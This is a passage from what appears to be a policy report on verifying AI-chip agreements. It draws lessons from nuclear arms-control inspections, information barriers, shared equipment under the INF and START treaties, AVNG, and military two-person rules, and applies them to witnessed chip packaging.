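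The two governments identify several points at which a host might have diverted material. They question whether a real host would have taken the risk, since it could not have planned for those opportunities and they were unlikely to recur. This is a fair argument for a single bomb, but it is less reassuring for chips, because a packaging plant repeats the same steps every day, perhaps for months, and a patient host could learn when the inspectors tend to look away.

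During the exercise, Luvania's inspectors became aware that other countries would scrutinise their conclusions, and they felt growing pressure to deliver what the two sides had agreed. Relations between the teams also grew friendlier over the week. Norway and the United Kingdom say this has happened in real inspections too and can help build trust, but that inspectors must remain professionally detached. An inspector who likes the hosts and wants the treaty to succeed may be slower to report a broken seal.

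The inspectors could not prove that the object was an Odin bomb. The instrument showed that it contained the declared material, and a few documents with serial numbers and dates were consistent with the host's account. But a host could have supplied a fake containing the right material, and the chain of custody would have tracked the fake to the store. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. The equivalent problem for chips is establishing that the wafers arriving at the test house carry the circuit the two sides agreed on.

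### The less successful visit of 2010

In December 2010 the partners swapped roles, and Norwegian inspectors visited a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, in an area that the UK does not use for dismantling warheads. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the task as another familiarisation visit, this time to a building that receives and stores weapons. The Norwegians had to understand the building and its routes, look at the containers, try out seals and plan how to use a radiation detector there. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help.

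The Norwegians left without fully understanding the building or its role in the dismantling. The hosts would not give them plans and described the building ambiguously, so the two sides misunderstood each other about what it was for. The hosts also refused to discuss how the containers were made. Without that information, the inspectors could not tell whether a seal would protect a container or whether the hosts could fool the detector, and they did not find a suitable inspection strategy.

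Safety rules hampered the inspectors more than they had expected. Explosives and fire regulations changed their plans, shortened their time inside the facility and limited how they could talk to one another.

The large difference from 2009 suggests that inspectors' confidence depends heavily on how helpful the host chooses to be, but the task, the site and the hosts' instructions had all changed, so nobody can say how much each mattered. In 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom recommended agreeing on clear written procedures well before any visit, because only these protect either side if the other changes its behaviour. They also expected that inspectors would need several visits before they could design a procedure, and that any change to a plant's routine would need the consent of national safety regulators, which could take a long time.

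Plant (2019) reports in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, a study of British verification research, that Norwegian participants called the visit a turning point because it convinced them that the security problems the British had been describing were real.

### How the information barrier works

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Luvania's inspectors needed to know whether a closed container held the declared material, but a full measurement could have revealed details of the bomb's design. The partners therefore built an instrument that took the full measurement and kept it to itself:

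1. A germanium detector picks up gamma rays from the container and registers the energy of each. Every radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own characteristic energies, so the pattern identifies the material.
2. An electronic unit records the energies.
3. Software in the unit checks the recorded pattern against criteria that both sides agreed beforehand.
4. A green light comes on if the declared material is present. A red light means that it is absent or that there is too little of it.
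5. The unit deletes all the data.

The 2009 version of the instrument tested for cobalt-60, and the partners then adapted it to plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, with a small share of plutonium-240, and a state may regard the exact mixture in its warheads as secret. The new version calculates the ratio of the two isotopes but shows only whether it is above an agreed threshold.

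In autumn 2012 the partners tested this version on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards body, present. They made the calculation more accurate and in 2014 tested it again on internationally recognised standard samples. They used the results to estimate how often the instrument would wrongly pass or fail an object in a laboratory.

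The information barrier shows only a single coloured light. This protects the host's secrets, but the inspectors can't check the measurement behind it. If the host had rigged the box to show green for any object, the display would look the same. The host, in turn, worries that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in the box to read out the full measurement later. The UK and Norway therefore designed the box together, so that each side knew what it should contain and could look for anything else.

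The partners built two copies of the jointly designed information barrier, one at the Atomic Weapons Establishment and one at two Norwegian institutes. The electronics consist of standard commercial components in separate modules, arranged so that inspectors can easily spot an unauthorised change. The partners wrote the plutonium software in both Ada and assembly code to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read, but a compiler has to translate it into the binary code the machine runs, so inspectors who approve the Ada version also have to trust the compiler. Assembly code is tedious to read but corresponds closely to the binary.

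The modules also let inspectors examine the hardware. Before a measurement, they can ask the host to swap any module for another and can then examine the modules thoroughly. After the measurement, they can take every module except the data processor, which has handled the secret reading. This resembles MacArthur and colleagues' proposal to use one copy and dismantle another. It protects the inspectors only if they, not the host, choose at random which module goes to the laboratory.

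None of this happened during the June 2009 exercise. Under the script, both sides had already authenticated and certified the equipment. This is a serious gap for a chip treaty, because both sides must accept the verification chip itself, and the exercise took acceptance of the equipment for granted.

By 2015 the instrument could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom were still working out how to interpret a green or red light when they did not know what was in the container. They stressed that it was a research tool and that several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. They also described it as elaborate and time-consuming to authenticate equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then keep custody of it. A green light would not settle the initialisation problem, since a lump of suitable plutonium would produce the same result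 as a warhead.

According to Plant, the hard part was designing and building equipment that both parties would trust, rather than detecting nuclear material. He says this problem has limited the technology's use in treaties. The project ended in 2016 with the publication of the complete design, code and performance data on a website. Other researchers have analysed the design since, but Plant notes that it has not become central to later work.

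### Trust, confidence and the student exercises

The first exercises left the partners unsure what their inspectors had meant by "high confidence". They asked how inspectors gain or lose confidence, whether anyone can measure it, and how much is enough. To study this, they worked with King's College London to design exercises for students. They ran six between 2013 and early 2015, with students from British, American, German, Russian, Egyptian and South African universities. According to Plant, the exercises took place at the site of a research reactor in Kjeller, Norway.

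King's distinguished confidence from trust, which inspectors often conflate. Confidence is what a person knows to be true based on evidence, while trust is what a person believes to be true because of positive expectations about the other side's motives. The organisers controlled the technical information the students received and the human factors that might affect trust, then observed how each changed the students' assessment of the inspection. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and comments the students made during play. King's was still analysing the data when the two governments reported in April 2015, so their paper describes the method but gives no results.

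The distinction between trust and confidence is useful even without the results. Norway and the United Kingdom point out that states can trust each other and still have little ability to detect cheating, or distrust each other and be quite sure they would notice it. A treaty between rivals has to work in the second way. The two governments warn that familiarity can lead inspectors to mistake trust in their hosts for confidence in the process, which is a reason to be cautious about the friendly atmosphere of June 2009.

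### The exercise with the United States and Sweden

In 2015 the United States and Sweden joined the UK and Norway in what became the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. After two years of preparation, the four states held a two-week exercise called LETTERPRESS in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England. The exercise covered the withdrawal of warheads from deployment, which Plant considers more relevant to present-day arms control than dismantling. The teams followed realistic handling procedures and used casings and containers from the WE177, a retired British bomb, along with much of the base's old nuclear infrastructure.

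Feedback from participants seems to have been excellent, but the four governments have given only general briefings, and Plant found no detailed public report. He also noticed that the group at first said it would produce a model verification protocol for the international community, but by 2018 was offering "model verification strategies", which commit the governments to less. Three years after the exercise, Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, still listed how to keep custody of monitoring equipment inside secure facilities and how to trust equipment among the key challenges.

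### What the US–UK programme learned about equipment

The United States and the United Kingdom had been running a larger programme since 2000. A 1958 agreement lets them exchange classified nuclear information, so they could test methods on real warheads knowing that a failed method would not cause a security breach. The joint report from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) covers the first fifteen years. Plant judges that the programme did far more than the Norwegian one, with far less publicity.

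The four access exercises between the UK and the US took place at working weapons plants and were difficult even for these close allies. In 2002, at Burghfield in England, minor issues in the early negotiations grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. In 2006, at the Pantex plant in the United States, the hosts prepared scripted answers to protect their secrets, and at first the visitors wondered whether they were talking to real plant staff. In 2008, at Burghfield, the exercise tracked the dismantling of two warheads over two weeks. One lesson was that monitoring teams have to pass on information carefully when shifts change. A chip packaging plant that runs day and night would have several such handovers every day.

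The 2008 exercise also used a person as the information barrier. A physicist from a US weapons laboratory did by hand what the instrument would otherwise have done. The UK Ministry of Defence allows for this, saying that a barrier can consist of hardware or of procedures that all the parties control. Rival states in a treaty would have more trouble agreeing on such a person.

The two countries prepared for the 2011 exercise for eighteen months, playing fictitious states negotiating a treaty. The hosts then dismantled a detailed mock-up containing real fissile material inside a "room within a room", a temporary boundary fitted with cameras, seals, tamper-indicating panels and radiation detectors. A test house could use a similar boundary to separate the witnessed test line from other work in the building.

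Between the exercises, specialists worked on the equipment in a series of chain-of-custody meetings, which began at PNNL in April 2006 and continued until 2014. They tried out tags and seals side by side in the laboratory, including tags made of reflective particles, ultrasonic tags and enclosures laced with optical fibre. Participants in the first workshop on authentication, held at Sandia National Laboratories in 2009, found several technologies less useful than they had expected. They also found that different groups meant different things by "authentication".

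The 2011 exercise exposed the conflict between the host's wish to keep equipment certified and the visitors' wish to keep it authenticated. When specialists met again at Sandia in 2014, they reviewed what had worked and discussed joint development at length. As NNSA explains, if both sides design and build a system together, neither has to examine an unfamiliar one. They can also plan for certification and authentication from the start, rather than having to authenticate a device designed only for certification. The two countries began building a radiation portal monitor this way in 2013, but by 2015 they had not yet demonstrated it in a weapons plant.

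The report concludes that monitoring warheads and sensitive processes is technically feasible, but that the methods take time to develop and that safety and security procedures at weapons plants are hard to adapt.

### How much the exercises prove

Every published exercise involved friendly states. The partners raised this with outsiders in December 2011, at a London workshop for delegates from twelve non-nuclear states and the United States. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's report, delegates found the scenario realistic compared with inspections they knew, but thought real ones might be more hostile. They also thought that teams with other cultures, personalities and experience might get different results, and that the Norwegians' good English had helped.

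The main reply at the workshop was that both sides of a real treaty would want it to succeed, because failure would damage the process and might damage the host's reputation. That holds for states that intend to comply, but a state that signed in bad faith would want the inspections to look successful whether or not they were. Less friendly states have had at least one contact. British specialists met with China's nuclear weapons laboratory in Mianyang before the 2015 treaty conference, but Plant says almost nothing about the meeting is public.

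Another criticism is that the bomb was a mock-up. In 2009 the Norwegian hosts had no real secrets to protect, and the weapons experts were on the inspecting team. Later exercises partly addressed this by using a real weapons site, real fissile material and real bomb casings.

A bigger limitation is that Norway and the United Kingdom report no attempt by Torland to cheat, though they mention moments when it might have diverted material. The June 2009 exercise therefore showed that inspectors could carry out the procedure and feel confident in it, but not how often they would catch a host who broke the rules. The US–UK programme ran something closer to a real test in 2005, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Specialists measured unidentified objects and judged whether the results fitted a set of declarations before learning what the objects were. No single technique could confirm all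 the declared properties. A chip treaty could borrow this design by having a referee plant altered chips or swap some trays without telling the inspectors.

Plant raises a more political doubt, about whether the British work was meant to achieve disarmament or only to appear to do so. The UK had cut its arsenal about as far as its own deterrence policy allowed, and none of those cuts had been verified. Verification research gave the UK something to present to other states, and had earlier helped Labour governments satisfy party members who opposed nuclear weapons. Plant estimates that the work cost £2–3 million a year, less than a thousandth of the annual cost of the British nuclear weapons programme by his figures. He adds that the government did not involve the military unit that carries out its existing arms control commitments.

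He thinks the politicians responsible faced a hard choice, and he says the partnership with Norway made it seem normal for nuclear and non-nuclear states to do such research together. Overall, he sees progress since 1998 but no practical capability after two decades of thin funding. This affects how much the exercises prove, because the public accounts come mostly from the governments themselves, which may have some reason to present the project as a success. VERTIC did, however, observe the first UK–Norway exercises independently.

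### What carries over to a chip test house

Much of the routine from the exercises would transfer to a chip test house. The test house could give visiting inspectors an office outside the secure area, check them in and out, cover other customers' products and let its own staff run the machines under supervision. Glitter seals should work as well on a cabinet of chip trays as on a doorway, if someone first tests that they stick. The exercises also suggest that the host should have enough staff to escort inspectors and help them at the same time, and that the parties should go over the plant's safety rules and vocabulary before anyone travels.

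The radiation measurements have no equivalent for chips. In 2009 the inspectors could sweep a room and be fairly sure that it held no hidden source, because radioactive material emits radiation they could detect. A die emits none, and a worker could hide one in a sleeve or drop it into a bin of scrap. Inspectors would have to count dies instead, and even an accurate count would not reveal a swap in which a worker packaged a die brought in from outside and threw a genuine one into the reject bin. They would have to identify the rejects as well as count them.

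The June 2009 exercise was also smaller in scale. A whole team spent several days following one object, and the sealing alone strained the team. Witnessing a lot of 1,000 verification chips would mean following at least 1,000 objects.

The initialisation problem is easier to solve for chips. No state will let a rival cut open a warhead to check that it is real, but the parties can agree on an open design for a verification chip and take samples apart to compare with it. Because the design is not secret, they also have much less need for an information barrier. The need returns if one side keeps its test program secret. A test machine that shows only "pass" and runs software the visitors have never read is then an information barrier that one side built alone.

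The UK and Norway designed their information barrier to be as easy to inspect as possible. Inspectors could pull out its modules, compare the boards with drawings that both sides had agreed, and ask for replacements. Even so, after eight years of cooperation between friendly states, it was still a research tool. A verification chip has no modules that inspectors could remove, compare with drawings or have replaced, because its circuit is a single piece of silicon under a sealed lid. The circuit has far more parts than the instrument's boards, and examiners have to destroy it to see all of them.

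The instrument also contained chips to run its software, and checking a circuit board for unauthorised changes doesn't reveal what is inside its processor. Using standard commercial parts reduces the risk of a tampered processor, because a manufacturer who sells the same one to thousands of customers doesn't know which few will end up in a treaty instrument. A chip made specially for a treaty lacks that protection, because anyone who wants to alter it knows which production run to target.

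## How inspectors have shared equipment under arms-control and safeguards agreements

In the last years of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union began letting each other's inspectors into nuclear test sites and missile plants. Unlike Norway and the United Kingdom, they were rivals with real secrets to protect, and each had to accept instruments that the other had built or could have altered. The treaty texts and official histories show who supplied and examined the equipment, where it stayed between inspections and what happened when the two sides disagreed.

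### Measuring each other's nuclear explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, in which engineers bury an electrical cable close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the cable had to be within 10 or 15 yards of the blast, whereas the Soviet method measured earth tremors from many miles away.

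At their December 1987 summit, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to try their methods on the same explosions. The resulting Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one test in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams attended both tests with their own monitoring equipment, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Photographs in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show American airmen loading 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that the Soviets invited the American team to use its own drilling rig there, so that the hole for the cable would meet American standards.

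Each side measured the same explosion with its own instruments, so neither had to trust the other's, but the host had to accept foreign equipment a few metres from its bomb. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive, and should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. The Americans had wanted that result from the start, but the comparison did help the two sides agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

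A test house could copy part of this arrangement. Each side could bring its own test machine, run the same program on the same finished chips, and compare results with the other side. But a test machine can also write to a chip, so the parties would have to shut off the chip's test functions before connecting the second machine.

### X-raying missiles at the gate in Votkinsk

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range but let the Soviet Union make the SS-25, a long-range missile that the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as essentially a variation of the banned SS-20. Missiles left the assembly plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, in closed canisters, so the Soviet Union might have shipped SS-20s disguised as SS-25s. The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live outside the gate and check what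 came out. Up to 30 Soviet inspectors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams started work in July 1988.

The fullest account is Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the US inspection agency. The Federation of American Scientists has put chapters of it online. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors watched departing traffic, patrolled the fence, and inspected vehicles carrying missile stages or cargo above an agreed size. American escorts confirmed their measurements, which caused little trouble because lengths are easy for anyone to check.

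At Votkinsk the Americans also wanted to use CargoScan, a powerful X-ray machine that could image the inside of a missile's railcar. They supplied the machine, and Soviet engineers put up the buildings for it. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents before installation, and the equipment and operating procedures before anyone could scan a missile. An agreement signed in December 1989 set out the equipment and procedures for both sites.

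In late February 1990, Soviet officials raised new concerns about how the system stored its images on magnetic tape, how the two sides would operate it together and whether it was safe. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point by citing the treaty and the December agreement, but the Soviets disagreed.

On 1 March, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. Peterson asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while senior officials in both countries discussed the problem. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the missile away and that more would leave without a scan. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty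 rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, as the treaty allowed, and they did. Two more missiles left the same day after only a manual inspection.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The Los Angeles Times believed this was the highest-level complaint about the treaty so far. Each government sent a small team to Votkinsk, and after five days of talks they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could do under the December agreement. The machine was scanning missiles by the end of March, about 20 months after the inspectors arrived.

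The two sides settled the dispute, but three missiles left without a scan in the meantime. This shows how a host can use its right to approve equipment to delay an inspection. Visitors to a chip line would be in a stronger position because they could refuse the lot, and a verification chip is no use until both sides accept it. But a state that wanted to put off monitoring could keep finding fault with the test machine. The parties would need a deadline for objections and a place to hold chips under joint custody while experts dealt with each objection.

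Votkinsk also gives an idea of how many staff joint witnessing would need. Up to 30 people lived there on about 2.5 acres to monitor the traffic out of one plant, and they had to ask a day ahead to leave. Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who worked there from 1991, recalled in a letter that every inspector, whatever their main job, sat 12-hour shifts several times a week, day and night, all year round. Each side needs about eight inspectors working 42 hours a week to keep two of its people at one post around the clock. If a packaging plant had four such posts and production lasted for months, each side would need 32 inspectors, slightly more than the whole team at Votkinsk.

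### Radiation detectors under START and New START

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START, limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, and Russia took over the Soviet role after 1991. Inspectors sometimes had to confirm that a cruise missile was not nuclear, which they did with portable neutron detectors. The inspecting state supplied these detectors, and the host had reason to worry about what else they could do. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* sets out the rules that the parties agreed:

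1. The inspecting state gives the host one of each item, apart from the radioactive calibration source, to buy or examine. The host has 30 days to decide whether inspectors may use that model.
2. The inspecting state then brings up to three full sets to the airport or other point of entry. The host has five days to examine them and may take them partly apart, in the owner's presence and without damaging them. The owner then checks that they still work.
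3. The sets stay in the host's country, in a secure room and in tamper-proof containers that the inspecting state provides.
4. When an inspection team arrives, it examines the containers while the host's escort watches. It chooses one of the stored sets, or an extra set it has brought, and has up to four hours to test it.
5. At the weapons site, the inspectors choose where on the missile to measure. The host's escort positions the detector and takes the readings while they watch.

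If either side decides that someone has tampered with all the stored containers, the inspectors may use the extra set after the host examines it. They may also use it if all the stored sets fail with no sign of tampering. In that case, the inspection can start up to 12 hours late, and the owner must take the failed sets home and explain why they failed.

These rules largely solve the problem of the last private inspection. The host can study a sample alone for 30 days, but it can examine the sets that inspectors will use only when the owner is present. The owner's containers then protect those sets during storage in the host's country. Letting inspectors choose among three sets adds protection, because a host that altered one could not be sure they would pick it.

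The rules also prevent arguments about the readings. The escort first takes two readings of natural background radiation, away from the missile, and averages them. If the average is B, the missile passes when the average of two readings beside it is no higher than

**B + 4√B**

rounded up. For a background of 100 counts, the limit is 140. Radiation counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the count, and the difference between two averages of two readings varies by about √B. A harmless missile would therefore exceed the limit by chance at a given point only about once in 30,000 tries. Laboratories examining sampled chips would need a similar agreed limit, but first the parties would have to measure how often a sound chip looks suspicious.

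START also covered equipment for permanent monitoring posts like the one at Votkinsk. Under the U.S. State Department's *Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol*, both parties put their seals on the packed cargo. The head of the monitoring team and a host escort examined the seals together on arrival, and the monitors opened the containers in the escort's presence. Inspectors could seal a shipment of verification chips in the same way. The seals would protect the chips only between packing and arrival, so both sides would need to be present when workers packed them.

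New START, which entered into force in February 2011, kept most of the detector rules but cut the host's examination of each delivery to eight hours. It also let the host supply the detectors if the two states agreed to this in the treaty's joint commission. The host would first provide a sample and documentation, and the inspecting side would have 30 days to accept it. The inspecting side could partly take apart the sets the host delivered and put its own seals on them. Without an agreement, the inspectors would use their own detectors.

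Host states also supplied the satellite receivers that inspectors used to check the locations of missile silos. Each side picked a reference point with known coordinates, and a receiver passed if its reading was within 12 seconds of latitude (about 370 metres) and 12 seconds of longitude of those coordinates. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the host's escort kept until the group reached the silo.

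Under New START, a host could impound any item it thought could do something unrelated to the inspection. This comes close to Brotz's requirement that equipment have the agreed functions and no others. Such a rule is easy to apply to a battery-powered counter that displays a number, but much harder to apply to a chip with millions of transistors.

The parties could also replace old equipment. *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors had recently used a new detector in Russia for the first time.

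### Equipment shared with the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) shares equipment more routinely, though its partners are not rivals. Euratom's inspectors visit many of the same European plants, and the two bodies have shared instruments at some of them since a 1992 arrangement called the New Partnership Approach. At some large automated plants, the agency also uses the operator's instruments, because a second set would be expensive or would not fit. In either case, the agency insists on being able to reach its own conclusions.

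To rely on shared equipment, the agency has to know that nobody altered a reading between the instrument and the inspector. One method is to copy the signal as close to the sensor as possible, before it reaches the operator's computers, and to protect the cable with seals. Another is to cryptographically sign the data where the instrument produces it.

Visiting inspectors at a test house could use the first method. They could record the signals passing between the test machine and each chip, then compare the recordings with the results the host reported. They would then not have to trust the host's software to report results accurately.

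### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began designing a way for the agency to monitor plutonium that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes. Some of it still had shapes and compositions that would reveal how the weapons worked. The project lasted six years and involved 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a presentation to an IAEA conference.

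*Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) describes the main choices in the Trilateral Initiative. The parties considered monitoring only plutonium in unclassified forms, but this would have meant waiting while the states converted the rest at great cost. Inspectors could also have followed warheads from the moment they came off their missiles, but the parties thought this too risky for their secrets. They chose to accept plutonium in classified forms without trying to prove that it had come from warheads, which avoided the initialisation problem that troubled the UK and Norway.

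Inspectors would check that each item contained plutonium, had no more than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, and had a mass above an agreed minimum. The parties planned to use an information barrier because they concluded that the raw data from any of these measurements would reveal secrets to inspectors.

To decide how many stored items to check, the parties assumed that removing about 1% of the inventory could signal a strategic change. They never formally adopted this figure, but it guided their sampling plan. A sample of about 300 items gives a 95% chance of detecting a change of that size, as it would for a batch of chips.

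The inspectors would still have had to trust the measuring system, and the working group considered two ways to make that possible. The IAEA could build the system and have the two states review it, but the review might take 18 months. Or the states could build several copies, and the agency would take one away to examine and would seal the others. The group thought the second option more workable. It resembles MacArthur and colleagues' proposal for equipment with identical copies, and also drawing chips from a finished lot.

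The project ended in 2002 without monitoring any plutonium. Cliff and colleagues give mainly political and practical reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole weapon cores and wanted both states to submit similar amounts in similar forms, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's ambassador to the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. New administrations in both countries had other priorities, and a separate plutonium agreement in 2000 drew attention away from the project.

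The working group reported finding no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. Cliff and colleagues are more cautious and list equipment authentication among the questions still open when the project closed. The parties had designed a workable measurement and chosen a way to authenticate the system, but they never tried that method on equipment that inspectors would depend on.

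### What the Americans saw in Sarov

Work on the measuring system continued after the project ended and produced AVNG, which the Russian nuclear weapons institute VNIIEF built in the closed city of Sarov. According to Smith's *AVNG*, all three parties took part in the initial design and the United States paid for the final system. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how VNIIEF demonstrated the system to American observers in June 2009. Its authors came from both countries, and two of them worked at VNIIEF.

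American and Russian specialists had written the specifications together and met many times to review the design, parts and test results. By the time the observers arrived, they knew every component of the system. The custom electronics consisted of simple commercial modules, each with one clear function, so that an inspector could compare the system with its drawings.

In its secure mode, AVNG showed observers only red and green lights. In its open mode, used for material that was not secret, it also showed the full readings, so observers could check that the lights were right. This check would be pointless if the machine gave correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode, so the designers used two computers. The control computer had the information on whether the material was secret, but it could not send anything to the computer that made the measurement.

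The demonstration took three days, and the American observers were not allowed near the machine. They sat in a conference room in an open part of the site, connected by telephone to the Russian operators in the secure area. A video camera ran continuously, and each afternoon the observers watched the recording with Russian experts.

To check that the recording was genuine, the observers gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They also telephoned requests, including one for an operator to "smile and wave at the camera". They chose which plutonium sample the operators would measure next, and later asked for a calibration check with an empty container instead of the one that held radioactive sources. The displays changed as they should have in each case.

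The plutonium samples came from a Russian plant, and a Russian institute tested them. American specialists checked the institute's test data, and the operators sealed the samples before shipping them to Sarov. The video showed the seals being checked there.

Thron and colleagues conclude that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence and depends on many partial measures. In the demonstration, the measuring computer had no information about which mode the machine was in, but it could still identify a sample. A dishonest builder could therefore have programmed it to give correct results for the known test samples and show green lights for everything else. The baggage tag proved only that the video was recent, and the observers took no component home to examine. Thron and colleagues say only that the design would make it possible to choose electronic modules at random for examination.

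The Americans had earlier shown a measuring system of their own to a Russian delegation. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the Russians chose the sample for a repeat measurement and later examined the equipment closely while talking to the American experts, which brought them much nearer to it than the Americans could get in Sarov.

### Have the United States and Russia ever trusted the same electronics?

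Some 2026 writing on AI verification claims that decades of US–Russian arms-control talks never produced a chip design that both sides trusted. It concludes that such chips are probably unrealistic and that verification should avoid them. If true, this claim is a strong warning to anyone planning a witnessed packaging run.

The claim fits the record on chips, since none of these arrangements involved a jointly designed one. The START detectors and AVNG used ready-made electronics, and neither side needed to examine the circuits inside individual chips. Because ordinary parts were sufficient, the governments had no need to design a chip together, so these cases provide little evidence about whether they could have.

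For years, American and Russian inspectors working in each other's countries used detectors that the host state had examined and approved. Soviet officials also let an American X-ray machine scan their missiles, with new procedures after a dispute in March 1990.

However, a state can accept equipment without trusting it. Under START, the host accepted the risk that a detector had some hidden function because its own staff held the device, which ran on batteries and was at a weapons site only for the inspection. AVNG is the best example of an attempt to build electronics that both sides could trust. The observers gained confidence in it, but their government never had to rely on it in a real inspection. States would need to trust a verification chip much more than a neutron detector, because the chip would sit in a data centre for years and hold a secret key.

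### Who should supply the equipment

These cases, together with the UK–Norway information barrier, show four ways to divide the work:

| Who supplied it | Examples | How the other side protected itself |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectors | CargoScan, START detectors | Approved the equipment and procedures, or took the detectors partly apart and operated them |
| The host | Satellite receivers | Checked them at known locations and sealed them |
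| Both designed it, the host built it | AVNG | Reviewed the design, chose what to measure and watched by video |
| Both designed and built it | UK–Norway information barrier | Knew the design and could examine spare modules |

Letting inspectors supply the equipment works best when the host can control it during use. The host fears espionage, and a device that its own staff hold for an hour has little opportunity to collect secrets. This arrangement is poorly suited to a verification chip, which has to monitor network traffic continuously.

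When the host supplies the equipment, the inspectors fear false readings. They can accept a satellite receiver because they can test it at a place whose coordinates they already know. Inspectors could check a verification chip similarly by sending it known traffic, but a doctored chip could pass this test and give false readings later.

AVNG is the closest precedent for a witnessed packaging run. As with AVNG, both sides would agree on the design, and one would own the plant that did the work. The Americans in Sarov watched by video from another part of the site, whereas visiting inspectors at a test house would stand next to the line. The visitors would also have thousands of chips to choose from and could take some home to destroy, which nobody did with AVNG. But they could not check a finished chip against drawings, as inspectors could with AVNG's modules and the UK–Norway instrument.

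The plant's location also determines which side has more to fear from the packaging. If the plant belongs to the state whose data centres the chips will monitor, the visitors have to worry that it will alter the chips to miss training there; otherwise, the monitored state has to worry about spying. Under a reciprocal treaty, one lot could supply both states' data centres, with a random draw deciding which chips go where. A plant owner that altered chips to hide its own training would then risk sending some to its rival, where they would hide the rival's training.

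The Trilateral Initiative also left open what inspectors should do when they find an anomaly, including what it would mean for the items they had not yet checked. Under START, when a detector broke, the inspectors used another set and the owner explained the failure. An anomaly in a lot of 1,000 chips is harder to handle, because one altered chip in a sample of 50 suggests that there are others among the 950 that nobody has opened. If the rules void the whole lot, a single false alarm could set the work back by months, and a state that wanted to delay the treaty could claim that its own laboratory had found an anomaly. If the rules allow the rest of the lot into use, altered chips could go into service. The parties would have to choose between these risks before drawing the first sample, because once there was a finding, each side would know which rule suited it.

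## Two-person rules and witnessed key ceremonies

Treaty inspectors usually handle shared equipment for a few days at a time. A witnessed packaging run could last months, and someone on every shift would have to make sure that nobody was alone with a chip. Armed forces already work this way around nuclear weapons and secret codes. A small group of engineers and volunteers follows a similar routine when using the root key of the internet's domain name system.

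### The rules for weapons and codes

A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a sensitive item and requires each person present to be able to spot a wrong act by the other. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the purpose is to stop a lone person from performing an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon or a critical component. The Air Force told its crews to report a violation whenever a lone person in a restricted area, called a no-lone zone, had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing was out of place afterwards. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) has since replaced Instruction 91-104 and four other instructions.

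Two-person rules can restrict who counts as a valid pair. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* requires both people to belong to the department's personnel assurance programme and know the safety and security rules. Each must also have the technical knowledge to recognise a wrong step in the task and be in a position to detect it. The Air Force has barred two people with only interim certification from pairing up. A guard at the entrance could not count as the partner of someone inside, and an unqualified person with a job to do in the zone needed a full two-person team as escort.

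The Navy training text *Two-Person Integrity* calls for two authorised people whenever anyone handles cryptographic key material. It also calls for two combination locks on each container, with no one holding both combinations, and two locking devices and a physical barrier on the equipment. The U.S. Air Force applies two-person integrity to equipment that generates Top Secret keys as well as to the keys themselves. In a test house, the nearest equivalent to that equipment is the provisioning server.

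The American military is less strict about Top Secret papers. *Security Checks*, another Navy training text, explains that one person may be alone with them briefly during working hours, and that the two people need not have equal access. A verification chip needs the stricter rule, at least until the tester has shut off its test functions, because someone left alone with it for a few minutes might be able to load a different configuration.

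### When the pair are rivals

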